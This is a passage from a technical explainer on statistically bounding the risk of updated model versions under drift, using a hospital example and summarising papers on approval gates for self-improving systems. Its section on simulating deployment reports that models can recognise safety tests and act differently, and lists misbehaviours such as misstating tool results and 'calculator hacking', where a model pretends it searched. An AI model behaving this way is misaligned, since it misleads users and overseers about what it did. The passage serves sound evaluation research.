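The simplest forward method is a split by date. The developer trains on everything except the last two weeks and freezes the version, and the hospital scores it on the 400 cases from those two weeks. With 32 errors, the exact binomial bound is 10.6%. The held-out weeks are one and two weeks old, so the drift allowance is 0.75 points and the bound on current risk is 11.3%, below the limit. If the developer instead held out 40 random cases from each of the last ten weeks and the version again made 32 errors, the drift allowance would be 2.75 points and the bound 13.3%.

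The 11.3% bound applies to the version that will run, whereas the usual cross-validation interval describes the average risk of several other models. However, this version was not trained on data from the last two weeks. Refitting it on all the data after it passes would create a new version, to which the bound does not apply. The hospital could instead run the tested version while it evaluates the refitted one on new data.

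Developers who want to use more of the record can roll the split forward. Each fold trains on a fixed number of consecutive weeks and validates on the weeks that follow. With 16 weeks of data, four weeks of training and one of validation, there are 12 folds.

Rolling folds also don't need a stability condition. Each model is complete before its validation cases arrive, so the expected loss on each case is the model's risk, whatever happened earlier. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, by Yegor Baranovski, uses this fact to apply Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sequences. For the hospital's 12 folds of 200 cases, the margin is only 2.5 points, but it applies to the average risk of 12 different models, each in a different week.

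### How much weight to give older folds

Baranovski's November 2026 preprint is about using the rolling folds to choose a configuration, meaning the type of model and the settings that a developer fixes before seeing data, such as the depth of a decision tree. The developer picks the configuration with the lowest weighted average of fold scores. Usually every fold gets the same weight, however old it is.

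The preprint assumes that populations $j$ periods apart differ by at most $Lj^{\alpha}$ in total variation distance, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It then bounds the excess risk of the chosen configuration over the best one, where each configuration is represented by the model it would produce from unlimited data. For a loss between 0 and 1, fold weights $w_k$ fixed in advance, $J$ configurations and an error probability $\delta$, the bound has the form

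$$\sum_k w_k\,(\text{drift}_k+\text{fitting}_k)\;+\;\|w\|_2\left(\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(3J/\delta)}{2N}}+\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the smallest number of validation cases in any fold, $m$ is the number of validation periods in each fold, and $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The drift term of a fold grows with its distance from the present, up to a ceiling. On a long record with equal weights, almost every fold's drift term is at the ceiling, and the bound is too loose to be useful. Moving weight to recent folds lowers the drift part but raises the noise part, because $\|w\|_2$ is $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ equally weighted folds and 1 for a single fold. Using only the latest fold therefore multiplies the noise part by $\sqrt K$ compared with equal weights. The table shows the noise part for the hospital's 12 folds, with five configurations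 and $\delta=0.05$.

| Fold weights | Average age relative to the latest fold (weeks) | Noise part (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Halved every four weeks | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Latest fold only | 0 | 22.1 |

Halving a fold's weight every four weeks lowers the folds' weighted average age by about two weeks and adds only one point of noise. The middle row follows Baranovski's half-life rule, which sets the half-life to the length of the training window and needs no estimate of drift.

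Baranovski tested the three schemes on two public datasets, with training windows of five periods. In the first dataset, US survey data for 1975 to 2025, each configuration predicted a worker's hourly wage from a single characteristic. Sex was the best predictor until 1982 and education from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers a year, using the latest fold alone tracked this change soonest, while the half-life rule took until 1988 and equal weights until 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, one year of validation data was too noisy, and using the latest fold alone gave three to four times the excess risk of the half-life rule.

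The second dataset covered US flight delays from 2010 to 2025. Departure hour was the best single predictor in 137 of 186 months, and when another characteristic was best, it usually stayed so for only a month or two. Equal weights did best with 250 or more flights a month, because they did not respond to these brief changes. The latest fold did worst, even when Baranovski removed the validation noise by scoring each fold on all its flights. Seasonal weights did not help either, because when a characteristic other than departure hour was best in a given month, it was best again a year later only 12% of the time.

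The half-life rule was never the worst of the three in the main comparisons, which makes it a reasonable default when nobody knows whether changes will last. But with 250 flights a month, its excess risk was 2.4 times that of the best weighting.

The bound's numerical value is of little use. Nobody knows $L$ and $\alpha$ for these datasets, and Baranovski reports that the noise terms alone are about 200 times the observed excess risk. The bound also covers only the error from choosing the wrong configuration, and leaves out the error from fitting the model to limited data. Even a bound on both errors would only compare the version with the best available one. If every configuration had a risk of 20%, even the best choice would be far above the hospital's limit.

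### Replaying recent traffic through an unreleased model

The hospital can score a new version on past patients because it knows what happened to them. A chatbot has no stored outcome that shows whether a new answer is acceptable, but a grader can judge the answer itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this idea at OpenAI to predict how often an unreleased language model would misbehave.

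One study took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new version write the next reply. Another language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was the predicted rate for real use, and after release the same grader measured the actual rate.

A model can often recognise an ordinary safety test and may behave differently in it, which can make the test less reliable for estimating risk. Replaying conversations avoids this weakness. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the test transcripts in each group as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to 5.4%.

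The main trial predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
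| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

Across three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so replay distinguishes common problems from rare ones. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that provoked bad replies in the past, was correct in 7.

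For GPT-5.4, replay did about as well overall as the much simpler forecast that each behaviour's rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed substantially and for 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so replay's prediction is most useful as a warning when it differs clearly from the old rate.

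Williams and colleagues registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They revised them in April, after improving the method but before looking at the outcomes, so the trial was not a pure forecast. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures, so they do not treat the method's advantage over the usual test as confirmed.

These are also point predictions, not upper bounds, and 12 of the 20 were too low. Adding an allowance for sampling error would not have been enough. In the sample of about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three incidents, for which the exact binomial upper bound is 3.9 per 100,000. The observed rate of calculator hacking was nine times higher.

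To find the cause of the prediction errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, so any gap between replayed and observed rates had to come from the simulation rather than a change in what users asked. This gap explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that without it, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the replay system generated replies differently from the live one, a problem they say they have since fixed.

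Tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on the outside world. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation and the code as it was at the time. A model asked to tell real transcripts from simulated ones picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

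Replaying traffic also requires choosing a window length. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from the seven weeks ending on 31 January to predict a period that began on 12 March, so even the newest conversation was nearly six weeks old when that period began. They later found that, for the typical behaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, and concluded that the latest traffic might have been a better choice. This comparison is uncertain because the models' instructions changed during those weeks.

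Predictions based on much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent traffic. Outside researchers could therefore make rough estimates without access to OpenAI's records.

Testing can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replayed ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that ordinary tests have the same problem, because deployment usually involves far more queries than testing, even if both sets come from the same distribution. If 100 attempts to make a model produce forbidden instructions all fail, the exact binomial upper bound on the success rate is 3%, and at that rate 10,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times.

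### From a provisional bound to a record in use

In shadow running, the new version makes predictions on live cases but nobody acts on them, so it builds up a record without putting patients at risk. Under Feng's rule, this record replaces the provisional bound after one period.

The hospital can get a better bound by keeping any held-out weeks that the developer never used. The table compares two versions, both frozen at the start of week 7 with an error rate of 8%. The first has a provisional bound from 40 held-out cases, which the hospital drops when new cases arrive. The developer of the second held out all of weeks 5 and 6, and the hospital keeps counting those cases as long as they fall within its four-week window.

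| Present week | First version: bound on current risk (%) | Second version: bound on current risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18.8 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

The first version needs two weeks of shadow running to get below the 12% limit, while the second is below it from the start. If the hospital picked the second version from several candidates because it did well in weeks 5 and 6, its results from those weeks overstate how well it performs. In that case, the hospital should either correct for the number of candidates or count only the new cases.

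Shadow running can't show what happens when doctors respond to the new predictions, or how a conversation continues after a new model's reply. To find out, the hospital has to give doctors the new version's predictions for a small, randomly chosen share of patients. If it chose a single ward instead, the bound would apply only to that ward's patients.

A small release limits the harm but provides little data. If a tenth of patients get the new version and its risk is as high as the provisional 18.8%, the average risk across the hospital is only 9.1%, assuming the incumbent's is 8%. But those patients supply only 20 outcomes a week. Even with the best window, the bound would stay near 14%, because collecting enough cases would take so long that the older ones would need too large a drift allowance. To get the bound below 12% from released cases alone, the hospital would have to give the new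 version to nearly half its patients. It therefore makes sense to get the bound from shadow running first and use the small release to look for effects that only appear in use.

A chatbot gets enough traffic that even a small release is informative. At the rate observed for GPT-5.4, 10,000 replies would contain three or four cases of calculator hacking. At the predicted rate, the chance of seeing any in that many replies would be only about one in six.

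## How do errors build up over many version changes?

A hospital that considers a new version every month makes a dozen approval decisions a year. Losses can add up over these decisions, either because the approval rule permits small losses or because some bad candidates pass by chance.

### Bio-creep

An approval rule usually lets a candidate be slightly worse than the version it replaces, because the candidate may be cheaper or easier to explain and because no finite sample can prove that two versions are exactly equal. The largest increase in risk that the rule allows is the non-inferiority margin. A candidate passes if the upper confidence bound on its increase in risk is below this margin.

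Suppose the margin is one percentage point and every new version is half a point worse than the last. Each candidate is within the margin, so with enough data each one correctly passes its test. But after ten approvals the risk has risen from 8% to 13%, above the hospital's limit of 12%. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug development, where a trial may compare a new drug with the latest one to have passed such a test.

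In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue that software makes the problem worse, because developers can release updates quickly and adapt each one to earlier results. Developers may propose worse versions in good faith, for example when they drop some inputs to make a model cheaper. They may also do so for commercial reasons, since competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

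Creep can occur even if every candidate must improve in some respect. Feng and colleagues score a model on its sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition that it detects) and its specificity (the share of patients without the condition that it clears). A candidate must improve at least one of the two and may be up to five points worse on the other. Suppose each candidate loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the developer alternates which measure improves. Every two approvals then lower both measures by 1.25 points.

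### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies 50 times each. In the first simulation, the candidates got steadily worse in the alternating way just described. In the second, they improved for 15 periods and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, each candidate was four points better than the latest approved version on both measures. The table gives sensitivity in per cent; specificity was almost the same.

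| Policy | Steady decline: final version | Rise and fall: final version | Large improvements: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the incumbent | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

Comparing only with the incumbent lowered sensitivity by seven points in the steady decline. Comparing only with the first version prevented this loss but did badly in the second simulation, because the first version was weak and later candidates could pass even after losing much of what earlier updates had gained. Comparing with all approved versions avoided both problems but delayed good updates in the third simulation.

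A candidate can be tested against many earlier versions without lowering the error probability of each test. If the candidate is unacceptable compared with one of those versions, it can be approved only by passing the test against that version. If each test has a 5% error probability, it will be approved at most 5% of the time, however many other tests there are.

The hospital could compare each candidate with just two versions, the incumbent and a fixed reference. Suppose the reference is the present version, with a risk of 8%, and no candidate may be more than one percentage point worse than it. On an unchanged population, the risk stays at or below 9% after any number of approvals, unless a test wrongly approves a candidate. When a later version proves clearly better, it should become the new reference, or the hospital could lose the gain, as in the second simulation.

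Feng and colleagues call such upgraded references benchmarks. One of their policies allows the developer more error probability after each new benchmark. An approval alone doesn't bring this increase, because a developer could otherwise keep gaining it by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

### Scoring both versions on the same cases

All these policies need an estimate of the difference in risk between two versions. Scoring both on the same patients is the most efficient way to estimate that difference. Suppose the hospital runs the incumbent and a candidate on the same 800 patients.

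| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 720 | 16 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 32 | 32 |

The incumbent has 64 errors and the candidate 48, so the candidate's error rate is two points lower. This difference comes entirely from the 48 cases where the two versions disagree, and the candidate is right in 32 of them. If the two versions had the same risk, each would be right in about half of the disagreements. Under the exact form of McNemar's test, the chance that the candidate would be right in 32 or more is then the chance of getting at least 32 heads in 48 fair coin tosses, which is 1.5%.

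If the hospital had scored the versions on separate groups of 800 patients and found the same error rates, the corresponding probability would be about 6%. Pairing helps because it removes the variation from some patients being harder to predict than others. If the versions disagree on a share $\rho$ of cases and their risks differ by $\Delta$, the difference in loss has a variance of $\rho-\Delta^2$ per case, which is 0.06 here. With separate groups, the variances of the two losses add up to 0.13.

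In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) uses the same fact to reduce the number of labels needed. Staff can see where two versions disagree without knowing any outcomes, so they need to establish outcomes only for the disagreements, which in the example means 48 cases instead of 800. To detect a difference of $\varepsilon$, the hospital needs a number of cases that grows as $\rho/\varepsilon^2$. Only a share $\rho$ of these need labels, so the number of labels grows as $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$. Balachandran proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

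Some updates can be evaluated without labels, because the error rates of two versions can't differ by more than the rate at which the versions disagree. For example, suppose a compressed copy of the hospital's model disagrees with the original on 4 of 2,000 admissions. The exact binomial upper bound on the disagreement rate is 0.46%, so we can be 95% confident that the copy's error rate is at most 0.46 percentage points higher than the original's.

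Balachandran tested the method on more than 14,000 replayed streams of cases from 785 pairs of models. It cleared 56% of harmless updates without labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. The bounds failed in 0.02% of streams, below the 5% the method allowed.

The method requires two versions with the same prediction to have the same loss, so it does not apply to open-ended chatbot replies that a judge scores. The disagreements also do not show how high the risk is, so the hospital still needs labels from a random sample to check its 12% limit.

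### Comparing two versions over a window

The adaptive rolling window of Han and colleagues can also compare two versions. It estimates the current average of the case-by-case difference in their losses, then selects the version that appears better. If that version is actually worse, the estimated and true differences have opposite signs, so the extra risk is at most the error in the estimate.

Drift matters here only if it changes the difference between the versions. In the earlier example with versions A and B, both risks rose by half a point a week, but B's stayed three points below A's. A long window would bias the estimate of B's current risk but not the estimate of its advantage over A.

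The hospital cannot assume that drift always cancels in this way. If each version's risk can change by half a point a week, one could rise while the other falls, and the difference between them could change by one point a week. The drift allowance for a four-week comparison would be 2.5 points, twice the allowance for a single version. To use a smaller allowance, the hospital needs evidence that changes in its patients affect both versions similarly.

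For more than two versions, Han and colleagues use a knockout tournament, in which each comparison eliminates one version. They prove that, under some conditions, comparing loss differences finds a good version faster than estimating each risk separately. The method doesn't favour the incumbent, so it will choose a candidate with exactly the same risk about half the time. It limits how much worse the chosen version is likely to be than the best available, but not the number of bad approvals over a long sequence.

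### Sharing an error budget over an unlimited sequence

Testing every candidate at 5% isn't enough to control errors over time. If 40 useless candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 87%. A hospital that knows it will test 40 candidates can test each at 0.125%, by the union bound. If it does not know how many there will be, it can use shares that shrink quickly enough to have a finite total. Since $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, it can test candidate $k$ with error probability

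$$\alpha_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{0.05}{k^2}.$$

The chance of ever approving a bad candidate is then at most 5%. The count $k$ must include rejected candidates, since each could also have passed.

Smaller shares require more data. Suppose a candidate is two points better than the incumbent and disagrees with it on 6% of cases, as in the paired example. For an 80% chance of showing that it is better, the hospital needs about

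$$n_k\approx\frac{\rho-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}\,(z_k+0.84)^2$$

cases, where a standard normal variable exceeds $z_k$ with probability $\alpha_k$.

| Candidate | Share of the error probability | Cases needed | Weeks at 200 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 1,100 | 5.5 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 2,700 | 14 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 4,300 | 21 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.000000000003% | 10,400 | 52 |

The tenth candidate gets a hundredth of the first one's share but needs only about two and a half times as many cases. This increase is manageable if the population is stable. If the population drifts, 14 weeks of data may no longer reflect the current difference between the versions.

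The same shares also loosen the bound on a single version's risk. With 64 errors in 800 cases and the usual drift allowance, the bound on current risk would be 11.3% for the first candidate and 13.0% for the tenth. The tenth would therefore fail the hospital's 12% limit, although the first would pass with the same record.

Feng and colleagues avoid giving tests ever-smaller shares of the allowed error by controlling errors only within a moving window of periods. The policy that compares each new version with all approved versions keeps the expected number of bad approvals in the window below a chosen level, which was 0.2 over 15 periods in the simulations. When a test leaves the window, the developer can reuse its share, so the expected number of bad approvals over several windows can exceed 0.2. For long-running systems, they suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic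 approvals in between.

### Reusing one validation set

An error budget works only if the evidence about each candidate is unbiased. Reusing a validation set biases the evidence, even if developers never train on it directly. Suppose a developer scores 100 candidates on the same 800 patients, each candidate has a true risk of 8%, and their errors are independent. The best candidate will typically have a measured error rate of about 5.7%. If the developer builds the next 100 candidates from this one, the bias can grow, because the new candidates start from a version that suits these patients by luck.

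The most reliable remedy is to use fresh data for each candidate, as Feng and colleagues do. This also works when a candidate uses a measurement that the old records lack, such as a new blood test. Feng and colleagues point out that the methods for ranking many submissions on one test set in machine-learning competitions cannot evaluate such a candidate.

Another remedy is to limit what the developer learns. Suppose the hospital reveals only whether each candidate passed, and the developer decides in advance how to respond to each result. The second candidate can then be one of two versions, the third one of four, and the tenth one of 512. That makes 1,023 possible candidates over ten rounds, so the hospital can divide its 5% by 1,023. For 64 errors in 800 cases, the exact binomial bound on window risk would be 12.4%. With fresh data for each candidate, the hospital would only need to divide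 the 5% by ten, and the bound would be 10.8%.

Limiting the candidates' complexity has a similar effect. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that can change their own learning methods. In one example, the system fits a polynomial and keeps adding higher powers because each addition improves its results on limited data. Without a cap, it can eventually fit almost anything, and good results on past data no longer help predict results on new cases. The paper's rule therefore requires a minimum improvement on validation data and a cap on complexity that depends on the amount of training data. The cap helps because a bound that covers a whole family of models at once also covers whichever of them looks best.

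### Statistical Gödel Machines

Some AI systems now revise their own prompts, tools or code, and an automatic gate accepts or rejects each change. These systems can produce changes much faster than a hospital's developer can, so errors have more opportunities to build up. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for systems that learn from noisy data.

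In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test. The system freezes a candidate, sets aside a share of the error budget, and only then collects paired scores for the candidate and the incumbent. It adopts the candidate if the test shows a strict improvement. If each test is valid and the shares add up to at most 5%, the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

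This rule prevents bio-creep on a fixed task because each adopted version has to be better than the one before. However, it rejects candidates that are equally good but cheaper, and it does not guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

One experiment simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a program for numerical integration. When the only check was a quick one on eight tasks, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one change that brought no improvement. In a small image-recognition experiment, the full procedure adopted one candidate and rejected the next. Wu and colleagues describe this as a demonstration that the procedure can run, since two decisions provide little evidence about long-run error rates.

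They also warn about drawing a new random sample from the same pool of images for each test. This can be valid, but only for measuring accuracy on that pool. A system could keep improving on the pool without improving on new images.

### TRUST

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) consider ruling out any false acceptance too strict. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. Each acceptance makes later tests less strict, because one mistake among ten accepted updates is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also helps divide the error budget by rating which candidates look promising. Its mistakes can waste the budget but do not affect the guarantee.

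TRUST reuses one pool of validation tasks, so it requires stronger evidence from tasks it has used before. This correction is valid only if reuse makes a bad candidate look better by no more than a chosen amount. Gao and colleagues don't have a method for estimating that amount from data. Their default allows for an average bias of two percentage points in the score difference on reused tasks.

They tested the method on two language models and three benchmarks, covering questions that draw on several documents, reading comprehension with arithmetic, and programming. Each run had 30 rounds and 200 validation examples. The table shows averages over the six model-benchmark pairs.

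| Gate | Accepted updates that were not improvements (%) | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6 | 23.6 |
| TRUST | 2.8 | 24.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0 | 2.8 |

TRUST avoided nearly all bad updates, but its final gain was only slightly higher than the simple gate's because the simple gate accepted many more real improvements, which largely made up for its mistakes. TRUST's main advantage was steadier performance. Its largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the simple gate.

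The Hoeffding gate accepted only three updates across all the runs, which is not surprising with so few examples. With 200 paired scores, Wu and colleagues' Hoeffding test requires an observed gain of more than 17 points, even at an error probability of 5%. An exact test on the disagreements would usually need a smaller gain, so the result partly reflects the choice of test.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. With the settings used, it allows an average of up to 30% of accepted updates to be at least ten points worse than the incumbent. An update that is nine points worse doesn't count as unacceptable, so three such updates in a row could lower performance by 27 points without violating the guarantee. This is another form of bio-creep. It did not happen in the experiments, but a hospital would need a much smaller margin and a fixed reference.

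### Can total risk stay bounded while improvement continues?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a broad class of gates cannot both keep total risk bounded and keep accepting useful changes forever. Let $\delta_k$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $k$-th change if the change is unsafe, and $u_k$ the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is safe. Total risk is bounded if the sum of all $\delta_k$ is finite. Scrivens counts every accepted safe change as useful, so total usefulness is unlimited if the sum of all $u_k$ is infinite.

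The argument assumes that the gate sees certain features of each change, and that the features of safe and unsafe changes have overlapping distributions that stay the same over time. Hölder's inequality then gives

$$u_k\le C\,\delta_k^{\beta},$$

where $C$ is fixed and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\delta_k$ shrinks like $1/k^2$ and $\beta$ is greater than one half, the right-hand side has a finite sum, so the sum of $u_k$ is finite too. Scrivens notes that some schedules that shrink more slowly escape this argument.

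A separate result limits how useful the gate can be over any finite number of steps. In one example, the features have normal distributions one standard deviation apart and the $\delta_k$ add up to 1. The gate would then accept at most 87 of a million proposed changes on average, even if all of them were safe.

The hospital's paired test avoids this limit if the hospital can collect more cases for later candidates. Its error shares add up to 5%, so the total risk is bounded. With the sample sizes in the earlier table, each candidate that is two points better has about an 80% chance of approval, so the hospital will keep approving new versions as long as such candidates keep coming. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of $k$, so the millionth candidate needs only about four times as many cases as the tenth. The sample size grows in the same way in Wu and colleagues' formula,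 which does not rely on the normal approximation.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which applies to gates that have equally limited evidence for every decision. Larger samples make the test results of good and bad candidates overlap less, so $C$ is no longer fixed.

Drift can bring the limit back. Suppose the hospital can use at most 2,000 cases before older ones become misleading. A candidate that is two points better has a 96% chance of passing if it is the first candidate, 59% if it is the tenth, 19% if it is the hundredth and 4% if it is the thousandth. To avoid this decline, the hospital has to obtain labels faster or accept a guarantee that covers only a limited period.

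Scrivens instead proposes accepting only changes that are provably safe. If a model has a known safety margin, and there is a known limit on how much any change in its parameters can affect its behaviour, all sufficiently small changes are safe. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, and all 50 changes inside the permitted region met the safety criterion. However, the limit in that test was an estimate with a safety factor, not a proven bound. The criterion was loose, since a changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was less than twice the original value.

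### Guarantees that assume a fixed population

Most of these guarantees assume that the population stays the same.

- **Feng and colleagues:** the proofs for both error-controlling policies assume a constant population.
- **Wu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues:** the guarantees assume a fixed distribution of tasks.
- **Wang and colleagues:** the results require independent cases from one distribution.
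- **Balachandran:** the main theorems make the same assumption, although the paper also tests a windowed variant under drift.
- **Scrivens:** the main impossibility result assumes fixed distributions, and an extension allows them to change within limits.
- **Han and colleagues:** the comparison method allows drift, but it does not control the total number of bad approvals.

Feng and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. Their policy still controlled errors when the population changed but the ranking of versions stayed the same. In another simulation, each candidate was worse on average than the version in use but better at certain times. The policy sometimes approved candidates during their good periods. Sensitivity averaged 68.7% over the run, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated. A hospital that tested a candidate only in summer could likewise approve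 a version that is worse over the whole year.

### Updates in network intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems face frequent drift because both normal traffic and attacks keep changing. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied when such a system should replace its model. An alarm that traffic has changed shows that a new model may be worth training, but it doesn't show that the new model will be better than the current one.

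They used three public datasets and compared automatic replacement with several gates. The simplest gate scored both models on 32 or 64 labelled connections and approved the candidate if it did at least as well. In an early set-up, 23% of the updates that passed this gate were harmful on later traffic.

In that set-up, automatic replacement could be worse on average than never updating. This was partly because the comparison was unfair to the candidates, which had to use the incumbent's scaling of the input data and had only 512 training cases per class, while the incumbent had 2,000. Once each candidate had its own scaling and as much training data as the incumbent, the average harm disappeared and the gates brought no detectable average benefit. In thirteen replays of real traffic in its original order, automatic replacement never did worse overall than keeping the old model. Fernández-Barrios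 and colleagues caution that these replays do not show how often harm would occur in practice.

The study also tried stricter gates, including McNemar's test. These limit the chance of wrongly concluding that a candidate is better on the labelled connections, but not the chance that it will do worse on future traffic. They may also need many more labels. If two versions disagreed on 6% of cases, as in the hospital example, 64 cases would contain about four disagreements. Even if the candidate were right in all four, the p-value would be 6.25%, too high to pass at the 5% level.

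## How can risk bounds decide which version runs?

The approval rules in the previous section either accept or reject a candidate, and most of their guarantees assume a fixed population. Feng's learning-to-approve method (L2A) allows for limited drift. It can divide cases among several versions, and it can abstain from a prediction by passing the case to a doctor or ordering more tests. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss $\delta$.

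Suppose that doctors at the hospital misjudge 10% of the patients they assess without the model's help. Passing a patient to a doctor then carries a 10% chance of an error, so $\delta$ is 0.10.

### One round with three versions

Each option, including abstention, carries a weight from earlier rounds. A round has five steps.

1. The hospital computes an upper bound on each version's window risk. Abstention has a known cost, so its bound is simply $\delta$.
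2. It excludes every version whose bound is above $\delta+\tilde\epsilon$, where $\tilde\epsilon$ is a small margin. Abstention always passes.
3. It multiplies the weight of each remaining option by $e^{-\eta_2 M}$, where $M$ is the option's bound and $\eta_2$ is a setting, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. These are the options' shares of this week's cases.
4. When the outcomes arrive, it returns to the weights from before step 3 and multiplies each by $e^{-\eta_3 L}$, where $L$ is the option's average loss this week and $\eta_3$ is a second setting. It then rescales them again.
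5. If the developer proposes a new version, part of the weight moves to newer versions. A third setting, $\eta_1$, determines how much.

In the example, $\tilde\epsilon$ is 0.4 points, so the threshold is 10.4%. Version A is the incumbent, version B has run in shadow for four weeks on the same patients, and version C is new this week and has only 40 held-out cases. Each bound has 98.3% confidence, to allow for three versions. The settings are $\eta_1=0.5$, $\eta_2=100$ and $\eta_3=10$, which did well in one of Feng's simulations.

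| Option | Errors / cases | Bound (%) | Weight before (%) | Share of cases (%) | Loss this week (%) | Weight after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | – | 10.0 | 10 | 5 | 10.0 | 8 |
| A | 64 / 800 | 10.3 | 50 | 19 | 9.0 | 46 |
| B | 48 / 800 | 8.0 | 20 | 76 | 6.0 | 25 |
| C | 3 / 40 | 21.6 | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 21 |

B's bound is 2.3 points lower than A's. This multiplies B's weight relative to A's by ten, so B gets most of the cases. C gets none because 40 cases are too few to bring its bound below the threshold. If a fourth version arrives next week, it will start with about a quarter of the weight.

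In the printed algorithm, C keeps its weight while excluded, so it can return as soon as its bound passes. Feng's proof that the algorithm solves the intended problem instead sets an excluded version's weight to zero. The risk guarantee below holds either way, because it depends only on which versions receive cases.

Feng's method abstains at random on 5% of patients and predicts for the others with a weighted average of A's and B's predictions, in a ratio of one to four. Averaging is safe for a convex loss because the loss of the average prediction is at most the average of the losses. The 0-or-1 loss is not convex, so the hospital should instead pick A or B at random for each patient, in the same one-to-four ratio. Because the method abstains at random, the doctors receive a random sample of all patients rather than the patients who are hardest to predict.

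### Optimistic and pessimistic rules

A high $\eta_1$ suits a developer whose new versions are usually improvements, and a high $\eta_2$ suits a population in which recent performance predicts next week's performance well. The learning rate $\eta_3$ determines how strongly each week's losses change the weights that carry over.

Some familiar approval rules are special cases, or nearly so.

| Rule | $\eta_1$ | $\eta_2$ | $\eta_3$ | What it does |
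|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never uses a version |
| Blind approval | Close to 1 | 0 | 0 | Runs the latest version if its bound passes |
| Repeated t-tests | 0.5 | Very large | 0 | Runs the version with the lowest bound, if it passes |
| MarkovHedge | Between 0 and 1 | 0 | Above 0 | Weights versions by their past losses and keeps moving some weight to newer ones |

MarkovHedge is an older algorithm for combining predictors when the population may change in the most damaging way possible. It uses the confidence bounds only for the exclusion in step 2, because past performance would be a poor guide under such changes.

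All these rules come from one formula. Consider every possible sequence of approvals, such as "A for three weeks, then B". The method gives each sequence $s$ a weight proportional to

$$\pi(s)\,\exp\Big(-\eta_3\sum_{\text{past weeks}}L_s-\eta_2M_s\Big),$$

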